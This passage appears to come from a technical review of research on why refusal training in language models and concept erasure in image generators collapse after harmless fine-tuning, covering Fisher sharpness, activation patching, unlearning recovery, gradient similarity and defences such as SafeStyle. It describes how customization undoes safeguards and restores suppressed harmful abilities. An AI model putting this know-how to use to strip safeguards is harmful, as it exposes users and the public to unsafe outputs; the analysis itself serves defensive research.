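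The size of the loss also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the Llama model trained on about 10,000 extra examples resisted 90.5 per cent before customization and 47.0 per cent afterwards. The released model had resisted 44.8 per cent, so customization removed roughly all the gain from the extra training. On the 330 requests in the table, however, the same customized model was far less safe than the released one.

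### Fisher information

Ponkshe and colleagues had ranked directions in the weights by how far training moved them. Guo and colleagues instead ask how much a small move would matter, using Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to its weights. For a prompt x and an answer y, let g be the gradient ∇ log p(y | x). The Fisher matrix is the average, over many examples, of g times its own transpose:

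F = average of ggᵀ

If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the output probabilities shift by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

Each of the matrix's main directions has an eigenvalue, λ. Moving the weights a distance a along one of these directions shifts the output by about ½λa², so a step of 0.1 shifts it by about 0.5 when λ = 100 and 0.005 when λ = 1. Guo and colleagues call the largest λ in a part of the model that part's sharpness.

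They estimated F twice, first using refusals of harmful prompts as the answers and then using correct answers to science questions. Before the extra safety training, the most sensitive direction in each part of the model accounted for an average of 49 per cent of the measured total for refusals and 27 per cent for science. The extra training reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it at the end of the network. In one of the last layer's main matrices, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science.

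Guo and colleagues treat this sharpening as the reason refusals break so easily, but it could also be a result of the break. For a single token, the gradient g is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and the Fisher matrix in effect squares the gradient. If the probability of a refusal's first token drops from 0.99 to 0.9, 1 − p rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and its square grows a hundredfold. A model that has become less likely to refuse will therefore tend to look sharper for refusals. The science scores fell much less, which fits their smaller rise in sharpness.

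The higher concentration may also have a simple explanation. Refusals reuse the same few phrases, while answers to science questions vary, so the gradients for refusals probably point in more similar directions. The safety-tuned model was unusually flat before customization, which on its own would predict that refusals withstand small changes. The location of the sharpening is harder to explain this simply, because a fall in the probability of refusing should sharpen the middle layers too, but they became flatter.

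### The refusal signal inside the model

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final token-scoring matrix to the internal states after earlier layers. This gives a rough reading of where the answer is heading at each layer. Just before the first word of the answer, they compared the highest score among refusal words with the highest among compliant words. In the safety-tuned Llama, the refusal score rose above the compliant score in the late layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliant score rose earlier and ended higher, so customization had outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it.

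The logit lens only observes, so they also swapped internal states between the two models, which researchers call activation patching. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced the customized model's state after one layer with the safety-tuned model's. Let m be the score for refusal words minus the score for compliant ones. The effect of the swap is

(m after swap − m customized) / (m safe − m customized)

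For example, if m is −2 in the customized model, 4 in the safe one and 3.8 after the swap, the swap restores 5.8 of the 6-point difference, an effect of about 0.97. Replacing the customized model's state after the last layer with the safe model's restored 96.9 per cent of the difference. The opposite swap, which put the customized model's state into the safe model, made m negative.

The 96.9 per cent is not very surprising, because only a normalization step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so replacing the state there nearly replaces the answer. Swaps at earlier layers are more informative. They restored less of the refusal because the safe state still had to pass through customized later layers, which suggests that those layers contributed to the loss of refusals. This comparison is imperfect, because the swap covered only one position in the text and later layers also draw on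 the rest of the prompt.

### Repair

In both Llama and Qwen, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0 after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues also tried starting the model's replies with the opening words of a refusal, without changing any weights. This lowered the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with about 10,000.

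They reason that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must have survived. But Qi and colleagues found that pretrained models with no safety training responded to a refusal opening in the same way. The effect may show only that the model can continue a sentence sensibly.

Repair with ten examples is better evidence, provided that a model with no safety training would need many more. Guo and colleagues do not report that comparison, and such a model might also need few, since Zhou and colleagues used only 13 such examples to get safe responses to most of their sensitive prompts from a pretrained model. It is also unclear how useful the repaired models were as chatbots, because the tests of general ability after repair used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which would not show whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests.

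The evidence so far concerns whether refusals survive. The best evidence that harmful knowledge survives safety tuning is that Qwen gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on a hundred everyday instructions. Those instructions cannot have taught it about 330 kinds of wrongdoing, so if the automatic judge was right that the answers were harmful, most of the knowledge in them must have been in the model already.

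### Attempts at real removal

Some developers do try to remove knowledge from language models, but many of these attempts have also only suppressed it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that, for two methods of removing hazardous knowledge, training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that deliberate retraining recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy for every method tested, as long as the model had stayed useful for other tasks after unlearning. That condition matters because unlearning tends either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly, as *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from tests of six methods.

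Image models show the same trade-off. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish avoidance, where a model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from destruction, where it can no longer draw the concept well. They erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and looked for traces of each. One test searched for an input that would bring the concept back. Another added random noise while the model made the picture, and kept the best of several attempts. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept, and how often it recognized unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

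| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse at generating the concept, and STEREO trains it against adversarial inputs. Both left few traces of the concept here, but they also damaged unrelated concepts the most. STEREO was less thorough than these columns suggest. When Lu and colleagues let the original model make the first fifth of a picture and the erased model finish it, the concept appeared 21.2 per cent of the time with STEREO, against 3.2 per cent with gradient ascent.

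The noise test is especially useful because random noise contains no information about golf balls or Van Gogh, so whatever appeared had to come from the model's weights. Keeping the best of several attempts inflates the rates, but UCE and ESD still seem to leave much of the concept in place. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) similarly found that most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested on image classifiers left the supposedly forgotten features in the middle layers.

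### Subtracting a customization

When a developer erases a concept with a LoRA, suppression is certain, because taking the LoRA away brings the old model back. Kim and colleagues used this to study what a later customization learns. Call the original weights W₀, the safety LoRA S and the customization LoRA C. The customized model is then

W = W₀ + S + C

In this experiment, S suppressed nudity and C came from training on Pokémon pictures. The researchers subtracted C from the original model, giving W₀ − C. The resulting model produced less nudity, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. If C had contained only a drawing style, subtracting it should have made the pictures less like cartoons without affecting nudity. Subtracting S from the original model made it produce nudity from a prompt that was only suggestive.

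The customization (C) had apparently reversed part of the safeguard (S). Suppose S lowers the model's tendency to draw nudity by 3 units and C raises it by 2. The customized model then ends up only 1 unit below the original, and subtracting C from the original weights (W₀ − C) gives a model 2 units below the original.

The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures, with no rates, and Kim and colleagues say that the subtraction reduced nudity only to some extent. In a separate experiment with DreamBooth, they trained two customizations on the same five pictures of sneakers, one with the safety LoRA attached and one without it, then combined each with the original model. The model produced harmful images 62 per cent of the time with the customization trained with the LoRA, and 32 per cent with the other. Because the pictures were the same, the difference most likely comes from training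 against the safeguard. One pair of sneakers is too little to establish a general rule, but the result fits the earlier observation that nudity returned before the model had learned the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first moves the model back towards its original state.

### How quickly erased concepts return

To test whether erasure can be reversed, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or UCE, then retaught the models those objects with DreamBooth. A classifier recognized the objects in 74.88 per cent of the original model's pictures. ESD cut this to 0.48 per cent, and DreamBooth raised it again to 46.98 per cent. With UCE, the rate was 11.24 per cent after erasure and 58.25 per cent after DreamBooth. Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods only suppress the ability to generate the objects.

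That conclusion needs more support, because the training pictures showed the erased objects and DreamBooth is designed to teach models new things. Some scores ended up higher than the original model's. After UCE and DreamBooth, the classifier recognized chain saws in 98.5 per cent of pictures, against 77.25 originally. For styles erased with ESD, the similarity scores for Rembrandt and Caravaggio ended at more than four times the original model's. Either the models had learned something new or the scores had stopped measuring style properly. But UCE's rate for golf balls fell from 68.5 per cent to 15.0, so DreamBooth was not simply uncovering what UCE had left behind.

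Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tracked relearning as it happened. They propose an erasure method, CeFlune, which finds the parts of a model that respond most distinctively to a concept and retrains only those. To test it, they erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, then trained each model on pictures in that style and measured the share of generated pictures without the style.

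CeFlune initially suppressed the style in 99 per cent of pictures, but this fell to 6.5 per cent after 50 training steps and 0 after 100. ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent, although UCE and SPM had started at only about 50 per cent. AdvUnlearn kept most of its effect, going from 92 to 72.5 per cent. CeFlune had the lowest average failure rate of nine methods against adversarial inputs, so resistance to such inputs is again a poor guide to resistance to new training.

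AdvUnlearn's slow decline does not show that it removed Van Gogh's style. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, while the new training adjusted only the network that makes the picture. That network may have kept the style but stopped receiving the right vectors for it. If so, the new training had to link the altered vectors to the style, which could take longer than reversing a change in the picture network itself. AdvUnlearn did much worse in the tests of harmless customization by Li, Gu and colleagues.

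### A control for fast relearning

A model that has seen millions of paintings might pick up Van Gogh's style in 100 steps even if it had never seen one of his paintings. In that case, fast relearning would come from a general ability to learn styles, and the curves from Li and colleagues could look much the same whether the erasure had removed the style or only suppressed it.

Comparing the erased model with one that never learned Van Gogh's style would settle whether erasure removed the ability or only suppressed it. Researchers could train the second model from scratch on the same data without Van Gogh, then train both models on the style in the same way. If the erased model learned faster, the difference would measure what the erasure had left behind. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Li and colleagues report such a control, which would be expensive for a large image generator. A cheaper test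 could use an obscure style that the original model cannot imitate and compare how quickly the two styles are learned, though a style of equal difficulty would be hard to find.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers that had unlearned certain examples with a model retrained from scratch without them. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten examples was around 50 per cent. Fine-tuning on only the remaining data raised it to nearly 100 per cent, while the retrained model stayed at 50 per cent, so general skill at learning cannot explain the gap. The result held for many unlearning methods, but it concerns labels for individual pictures, and a style or an object could behave differently in an image generator.

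The objection is much weaker when the new training data leaves out the erased content. In the object tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, a model could not have learned to draw a ship from pictures of trout, however good it was at learning. Doshi and Stickland's results with unrelated text support the same conclusion for language models. The celebrity tests are less clear, but a model would still need to have kept the distinctive features of each face to reproduce it.

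UCE complicates the link between suppression and erosion. Lu and colleagues found that it left clear traces of erased objects and that DreamBooth could bring many of them back. But when Suriyakumar and colleagues customized UCE-edited models on other subjects, the erased objects barely returned. A suppressed concept can stay suppressed through a good deal of harmless training, as long as that training doesn't move the weights in a direction that releases it.

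## Why harmless data can push a model away from refusing

The third premise is that training on harmless data can move the weights in directions that matter for safety. For a single small step, this depends on an angle. Let g_c be the gradient of the customization loss and g_r the gradient of the refusal loss, which is low when the model refuses as its developer intended. A step of size η changes the weights by −ηg_c, so it changes the refusal loss by about

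−η(g_c · g_r)

If the two gradients point partly in opposite directions, the product is negative, so the refusal loss rises and the model becomes less likely to refuse. If they are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on refusals. A random update would nearly always be close to perpendicular to the refusal gradient, so either the updates from harmless data are far from random or the formula leaves something out. Researchers have proposed four explanations.

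| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful examples | Harmless data does more damage when it moves the weights in the same direction as harmful data would |
| Similarity to the safety data | Harmless data does more damage when it resembles the examples that taught the model to refuse |
| Training settings | The same data does little damage if the steps are small and not too noisy |
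| Curvature | Data that has no effect on refusals at the first step can still weaken them later, because the path bends |

More than one of these can be true at once.

### Similarity to harmful examples

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) scored harmless examples from Alpaca and Dolly by how closely they resembled harmful ones. One score compared gradients, and the other compared the internal states of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then fine-tuned the model on either 100 high-scoring examples or 100 random ones and tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests. They counted only the answers that GPT-3.5 gave the worst harm score.

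The original model gave no such answers. After training on random Alpaca examples, it gave them to 13.0 per cent of the requests, and after training on the examples with the highest gradient scores, to 66.5 per cent. With Dolly examples, the figures were 8.2 and 53.3 per cent. The high-scoring Alpaca examples also led to more such answers than random ones in three other models, although the gap was smaller for Gemma 7B, at 48.8 against 34.2 per cent. The danger therefore depends partly on the data, not only on one model's weights.

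Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics. Random samples of either kind did less damage than the selected examples but much more than ordinary random samples, with rates of 39.4 per cent for lists and 56.3 per cent for mathematics. When the researchers reformatted the answers in a random sample as lists, the rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent. They suggest that such data may change how the model begins its answers, from an apology to the first item of a list. This fits the evidence that Llama-2's refusals depend heavily on their first few words, and it would explain how data about recipes or arithmetic can affect answers about crime.

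The gradients explain less than these results suggest. He and colleagues measured the cosine between harmless and harmful gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. A negative value means that a small training step on the random examples should make harmful answers slightly less likely, yet training on them made the model more harmful. Training on a hundred random GSM8K problems led to harmful answers 41.0 per cent of the time, about the same as training on lists, though the cosine for GSM8K was only a fifth of that for lists.

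Ranking examples by the similarity of their gradients to harmful ones also gave strange results in Dolly, where the most similar examples produced a rate of 4.9 per cent and the least similar produced 47.9 per cent. The order was as expected only when the score also took refusals into account. Perhaps much of the gradient from a harmful answer reflects grammar, length and layout, which it shares with harmless answers. The score based on internal states also ranked GSM8K backwards, with a rate of 18.3 per cent for the most similar problems and 47.3 per cent for the least similar.

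This makes a later test by Guo and colleagues harder to interpret. They compared harmless Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted weakly, and random examples. They report that all three did comparable damage and conclude that gradient conflict is not the main cause. However, their published attack success rates, for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, cover only the random and low-conflict samples.

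| Model | Random | Low conflict, gradient similarity | Low conflict, another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-conflict samples did less damage in five of the six comparisons. When gradient similarity was used to choose them, the model's rate of answering harmful requests was 20 points lower on average, too large a gap to call the damage "comparable". Still, after training on any of the low-conflict samples, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests. This would be good evidence against the similarity account if the samples really had little conflict with safety. But the gradient ranking, as Guo and colleagues describe it, compares each example only with harmful data, and that kind of ranking failed in the earlier study. The test does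 show that fine-tuning can do serious damage even when the examples are not specially selected.

Which behaviour the training changes may matter as much as the topic or format of the data. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also lead it to answer harmful ones.

### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, compare customization data with the examples that taught the model to refuse. They argue that if a model learns to refuse from a narrow range of examples, it may overfit to them, and later training on data similar to those examples then easily disrupts what it learned.

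Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers made their own safety-tuned models. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama-2 on ordinary conversations mixed with safe answers to harmful prompts. For each customization task, they trained one model with the safety examples most similar to the task, one with the least similar, and one with a random selection. They then customized the models and had a moderation model judge their answers to harmful requests. The table shows the percentage judged unsafe.

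| Model and task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
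| 13B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar safety data gave the best result in every row, which is good evidence for some effect. It beat the most similar data by 3 to 10.3 points, and the figure in the paper's abstract is the largest of these. But in three of the four Alpaca rows, the randomly selected data did worst, when it should have fallen in the middle.

Part of the 10.3-point gap probably existed before customization. The 13B models given 5,000 highly similar safety examples already answered 16.7 per cent of harmful requests unsafely, averaged over the tasks, compared with 10.3 per cent for those given the least similar examples. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. When Hsiung and colleagues used all of their roughly 7,700 safety examples, the 13B model answered 53.3 per cent of harmful requests unsafely after fine-tuning on SAMSum, compared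 with 70.0 per cent for the best selection of 5,000.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on three customization datasets and a public safety dataset, then counted how many of each model's answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase.

| Customization data | Similarity to safety data | Answers without a refusal phrase |
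|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.002 | 16.0% |
| Alpaca | 0.005 | 18.5% |
| ORCA, 15,000 examples | 0.013 | 0.0% |
| ORCA, 50,000 examples | 0.013 | 0.2% |

ORCA, another collection of everyday instructions, was the most similar to the safety data and did almost no damage. This is weak evidence against Hsiung and colleagues, because the comparison covers only three datasets, measures similarity differently, and uses public safety data rather than the data Meta used to train Llama-2. All the similarities are also very close to zero, and Kim, Kwak and colleagues doubt that similarity alone can explain the result. The ORCA result is better evidence that ordinary instruction data does not always erode safety. ORCA's answers may be closer to what Llama-2 would have written, which would fit the finding that models lose much less safety when they train on their own answers.

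The two kinds of similarity are also hard to separate. Safety examples and harmful examples often contain similar requests and differ only in the answer, so customization data that resembles one set may well resemble the other.

### Training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that other researchers attribute to the data. Taking smaller steps and averaging more examples into each one (larger batches) cut the share of answers without a refusal phrase after training on Dolly from 15.96 to 4.62 per cent. General chat quality stayed about the same, and the researchers trained for longer where smaller steps slowed learning. Their explanation is that the original model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weights where it stays safe, and that large or noisy steps can carry it out.

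A simple calculation shows why gentler training could help even if the model learns just as much. The gradient from one batch differs from the average gradient over all the data by a random error. Suppose that the error along one safety-sensitive direction has variance σ²/B, where B is the batch size. After n steps of size η, the errors add up to a random displacement with variance

nη²σ²/B = Tησ²/B

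where T = nη is the total amount of training. If the safety loss rises as (k/2)s² for a displacement s, the random errors raise it on average by kTησ²/(2B). Taking twice as many steps of half the size keeps T the same and halves this damage, as does doubling the batch size.

A steady push in a harmful direction depends on T, not on the size of each step, so gentler settings do not remove it. If noise were the only cause, sufficiently gentle training would do no damage. But the remaining 4.62 per cent is higher than the 0.2 per cent that He and colleagues found, also by counting refusal phrases, for the same model before any fine-tuning. Either the settings were still not gentle enough, or part of the damage came from a steady push.

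Step size may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of longer training. Fraser and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after more passes through the data, while another team found more harm. In the experiments of Kim, Kwak and colleagues, large steps did most of their damage early, and the rate then stayed high. With smaller steps, the rate fell from 15.56 to 8.56 per cent.

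Training settings can't explain why some samples do much more damage than others under the same settings, as in the comparison of random and high-scoring Alpaca examples. But they do cast doubt on how well the other experiments represent careful customization. He et al., Guo et al. and Springer et al. all fully fine-tuned models with steps at least as large as those that did early, lasting damage in the settings study. The safe step size varies between models, so this doesn't prove that their steps were too large. However, in the experiments by Guo et al., Llama also lost a good deal of general ability, which a careful user would probably notice and try to fix.

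### How curvature can bend the path

Springer and colleagues start with the case that should be safe, where the customization gradient is at right angles to every direction that affects refusals. The gradient changes as the weights move, so later steps can point in directions that do affect refusals. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

Let x be progress on the new task and s be movement in a direction that affects safety. Both start at zero. The two losses are

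customization loss = −x − cxs

safety loss = (k/2)s²

Here k is the curvature of the safety loss, or how steeply the damage grows as s moves away from zero. The two weights are linked by c, and when c is positive, progress on the task makes it useful to increase s as well.

At the start, the gradient of the customization loss is (−1, 0), so the first step changes x and leaves s alone. Once x is above zero, the term −cxs rewards an increase in s. If the steps are very small, the weights follow

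dx/dt = 1 + cs

ds/dt = cx

where t is the amount of training so far. Early on, s is tiny, so x grows at a rate of about 1 and x ≈ t. The second equation then becomes ds/dt ≈ ct, which gives s ≈ ct²/2. Putting this into the safety loss gives

(k/2)(ct²/2)² = kc²t⁴/8

With c = 0.5 and k = 100, the safety loss is 0.005 at t = 0.2 and 0.08 at t = 0.4, so doubling the amount of training makes the loss sixteen times as large. The approximation is still close at t = 0.4, where the exact solution gives 0.0805.

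If the first gradient step had moved s directly, at a small rate ε, s would initially be εt and the safety loss kε²t²/2, so doubling the training would only quadruple the damage. Under the fourth-power law, a model can seem unaffected for a while and then lose its refusals quickly, even though the training hasn't changed.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this law under three conditions:

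- Safety depends mainly on a few directions with high Fisher information.
- The customization gradient is nearly at right angles to those directions at the start.
- The curvature of the customization loss bends the path towards them with a strength of at least γ.

In the toy model, γ = c√k = 5, and the safety loss is γ²t⁴/8. The law in the paper's main text has an additional factor for the curvature of the safety loss. The version in the proof leaves this factor out because γ already includes it.

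The proof also assumes that the original model is perfectly safe by its developer's standard, although an appendix weakens this assumption. The proof further assumes smooth losses and training in infinitely small steps without noise, and its result covers only the early part of training. The loss of safety that the paper calls inevitable follows only when all three conditions hold. The result depends mostly on the third condition, which assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions.

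Even then, the main argument has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage includes an error term that can grow as t³. When t is small, this error can be larger than the t⁴ damage and could cancel it completely. The toy model avoids this problem because its safety loss has no terms beyond s².

Changing the toy model's safety loss to (k/2)(s − cx²/2)² shows how the law can fail. All three conditions still hold, because the safety loss has the same curvature at the starting point as before and the customization loss hasn't changed. But the safest weights now lie along the curve s = cx²/2, and the training path follows that curve almost exactly. As a result, the safety loss at t = 0.4 is less than 0.00001 instead of 0.08.

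An appendix to the paper covers sensitive directions that rotate during training. In that case, the law holds only if the bending of the path is stronger than the effect of the rotation. The main text's statement of the law omits this condition, and it is unknown whether real models meet it.

### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested the first of their conditions and found that the Fisher information for 100 safe answers was indeed concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure how much the path bends, because doing so takes too much computation for large models. They also did not measure safety loss during training, so the fourth-power law has no direct test. The results of Guo and colleagues can't be used to test it either. The attack success rate of their DPO-aligned Llama was only about one point higher after 5,000 harmless examples than after 100, so nearly all the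 damage had happened before the first measurement.

What Springer and colleagues did test is an overlap score, which estimates how far fine-tuning moved the weights in sensitive directions. If Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix for safe answers, the score is

ΔᵀFΔ

The score was calculated for two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, after training on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, it was clearly higher for openly harmful data and for bad financial or medical advice than for SAMSum, random Alpaca examples or random GSM8K problems.

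The overlap score did not clearly separate the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected from less damaging datasets, even though full fine-tuning on those examples raised Llama's average harm score from 1.11 to 3.70 on the usual scale of 1 to 5. This exception matters because the bad-advice datasets are hardly harmless, which made the selected Alpaca examples the best test of whether the overlap score can identify harmless-looking data that does serious damage. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection used to compress the calculation added noise, or that Alpaca is too varied.

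Fine-tuning Qwen on GSM8K raises a similar problem. It increased the harm score from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice, even though GSM8K is one of the paper's low-overlap datasets.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new main directions into the weights, which makes Fisher information from the original model a poor guide. They also suggest that LoRA may require a score that accounts for how the path bends. Neither suggestion explains why the damage varied so much between the two models. LoRA training on SAMSum or GSM8K left Llama's harm score at 1.10, slightly below its starting value. On Qwen, LoRA training on GSM8K raised the harm score to 3.63, more than full fine-tuning did. The Llama results also contradict the paper's statement that all the fine-tuning increased harm.

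A more accurate overlap score would still not show that the path had bent, because it uses only the difference between the original and final weights, and a direct push could produce the same difference. Ponkshe and colleagues found more overlap than chance between useful and harmful updates, which makes a direct push quite plausible. Measuring the same model at many points early in training could help distinguish the two, since the damage to safety should grow with t² under a direct push and with t⁴ if the path bends.

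### Low curvature and returning concepts

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a theorem about erased concepts in which low curvature makes the problem worse. Their simplified image model predicts the noise in a picture by multiplying the noisy picture by a matrix W. Erasing a concept zeroes the part of W that belongs to that concept's subspace.

Their proof does not establish that any overlap with this subspace is enough to bring back some of the concept. A direct calculation shows that some of it does return, but for a reason that has little to do with overlap. For squared error and pictures with an average of zero, the gradient inside the erased subspace is

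−2√(1 − α)P_C

Here P_C is the projection onto the subspace, and α is lower when the picture contains more noise. The expression doesn't depend on what the new pictures show. The added noise covers every direction, including the erased ones, where the erased model has stopped predicting noise. Training on any noisy pictures teaches it to predict noise there again.

So in this linear model, some return is unavoidable even without overlap. Real erased models differ from it in that they can still remove noise well enough to make clean pictures. The theorem also fits poorly with the results for UCE, where erased celebrities and objects barely returned. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear models.

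The second part of the theorem concerns how far the weights move, and its logic applies more widely. Suppose the customization loss along one direction is

−bs + (h/2)s²

where b is the initial push and h is the curvature. Training lowers this loss until s = b/h. With b = 0.01, the weight moves by 0.01 when h = 1 and by 0.1 when h = 0.1. A weak push can therefore move the weights a long way in a flat direction.

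In the image model, the curvature is proportional to αλ + (1 − α), where λ is the largest variance of the new pictures within the erased subspace. If the new pictures hardly vary in those directions, the data does little to hold the weights in place. With α = 0.9, lowering λ from 2 to 0.1 reduces the expression from 1.9 to 0.19, so the same push moves the weights ten times as far.

Springer and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since in their theory high curvature increases the damage. But the two papers are describing the curvature of different losses. The curvature h belongs to the customization loss and limits how far the weights move. The curvature k belongs to the safety loss and determines how much harm that movement does. Together they give

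damage = (k/2)(b/h)²

With k = 100 and b = 0.01, lowering h from 1 to 0.1 raises the damage from 0.005 to 0.5. The most dangerous directions are flat for the new task (low h) and steep for safety (high k). In the toy model, c is also part of the customization loss, but it links movement in one direction to the push in another. This link can start a drift towards unsafe weights, and a low h then lets the drift continue.

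### A flatter safety loss that still breaks

Guo and colleagues measured something close to k. Extra refusal training lowered the sharpness of safety about a hundredfold in most layers, so by the simple formula, a given movement of the weights should do about a hundredth of the damage. But even the Llama model with the most extra training answered more than half of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. It did better than the released model, but by far less than the formula predicts.

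One likely reason is that sharpness describes only the effect of small changes, so a model can look extremely stable at its starting point and still be close to failure. If a refusal depends on a single first word, raising that word's probability p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the sharpness about a hundredfold. The log-odds of refusing, log[p/(1 − p)], only about double, from 2.2 to 4.6. If each step of customization lowers the log-odds by about the same amount, the model needs only about twice as many steps to become as likely to comply as to refuse.

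Guo and colleagues found that sharpness rose in Llama's last layer, which supports Springer and colleagues' broader point that the geometry of safety changes during fine-tuning. The rise also makes the Springer group's fourth-power law less useful for predicting the outcome, because the law relies on the curvature staying nearly constant.

In the image theorem, low curvature in the customization loss lets the weights move further. Guo and colleagues instead measured the sensitivity of refusals, so the flatter safety loss is not evidence for the theorem either. Testing the same idea in a language model would require measuring how flat the loss on data such as Alpaca is in the directions that refusals depend on.

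*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss for harmful content keeps its shape after fine-tuning, whichever method is used. The paper suggests that safety behaviour moves to less influential parts of the weights rather than disappearing. This fits the evidence that refusals are easy to restore, but it is harder to square with the sharp local change in Llama's last layer. Still, the overall shape could survive even if one layer changes a lot.

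## Keeping safety intact while customizing a model

People who customize a model and want to keep its safeguards have some advantages over the developer. They know what the new training data contains, can compare the result with the original model, and can test it before anyone uses it. The methods available to them leave the harmful abilities in the model, so the second premise still holds. Some methods address the first premise, that the safeguard lacks protection during training, by adding that protection. Others address the third premise by limiting how far harmless data can push the weights in directions that matter for safety.

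### Safety examples in the new style

The simplest protection is to mix some harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the customization data. The loss then rises if the model becomes less likely to refuse. But ordinary safety examples protect poorly against training in a narrow style. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of these examples and 10,000 requests for poems, its attack success rate on requests for harmful poems still rose by 16.6 points. The training data included many harmless requests for poems but no harmful ones.

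The SafeStyle defence rewrites 50 safety examples in the style being taught and adds them to the 10,000 other training examples. If the customization data contains many styles, a language model identifies common style phrases and adds them to the safety examples. The table shows two changes in percentage points, first in attack success rate and then in how often a judge preferred the model's styled answers to GPT-4o's.

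| Defence | Llama, poems | Qwen, legal documents | Gemma, poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +39.4 / +16.8 | +70.5 / +29.1 | +28.2 / +10.9 |
| Ordinary safety examples | +16.6 / +16.9 | +44.5 / +29.8 | +19.4 / +10.4 |
| Freezing safety-related layers | +25.3 / +15.1 | +72.1 / +30.0 | +28.3 / +9.8 |
| Constraining the first tokens | +0.6 / +12.2 | +2.3 / +11.5 | +0.2 / +7.8 |
| SafeStyle | −1.5 / +16.6 | −6.4 / +29.7 | −0.6 / +8.9 |

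Constraining the first tokens, the method from Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety, protected refusals almost as well as SafeStyle but kept the models from learning much of the style. That makes sense if refusal and style both depend on how an answer opens. Freezing layers did not help preserve safety in Qwen or Gemma, which fits the earlier evidence that training can undo safety by changing the weights that aren't frozen.

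SafeStyle was the safest option for nearly every model and style. One exception was code requests on Gemma, where adding a safety system prompt after training did slightly better. Matching the style matters less when the training data is varied. After training on Dolly, Llama's attack success rate rose by 41.6 points without a defence, but fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle.

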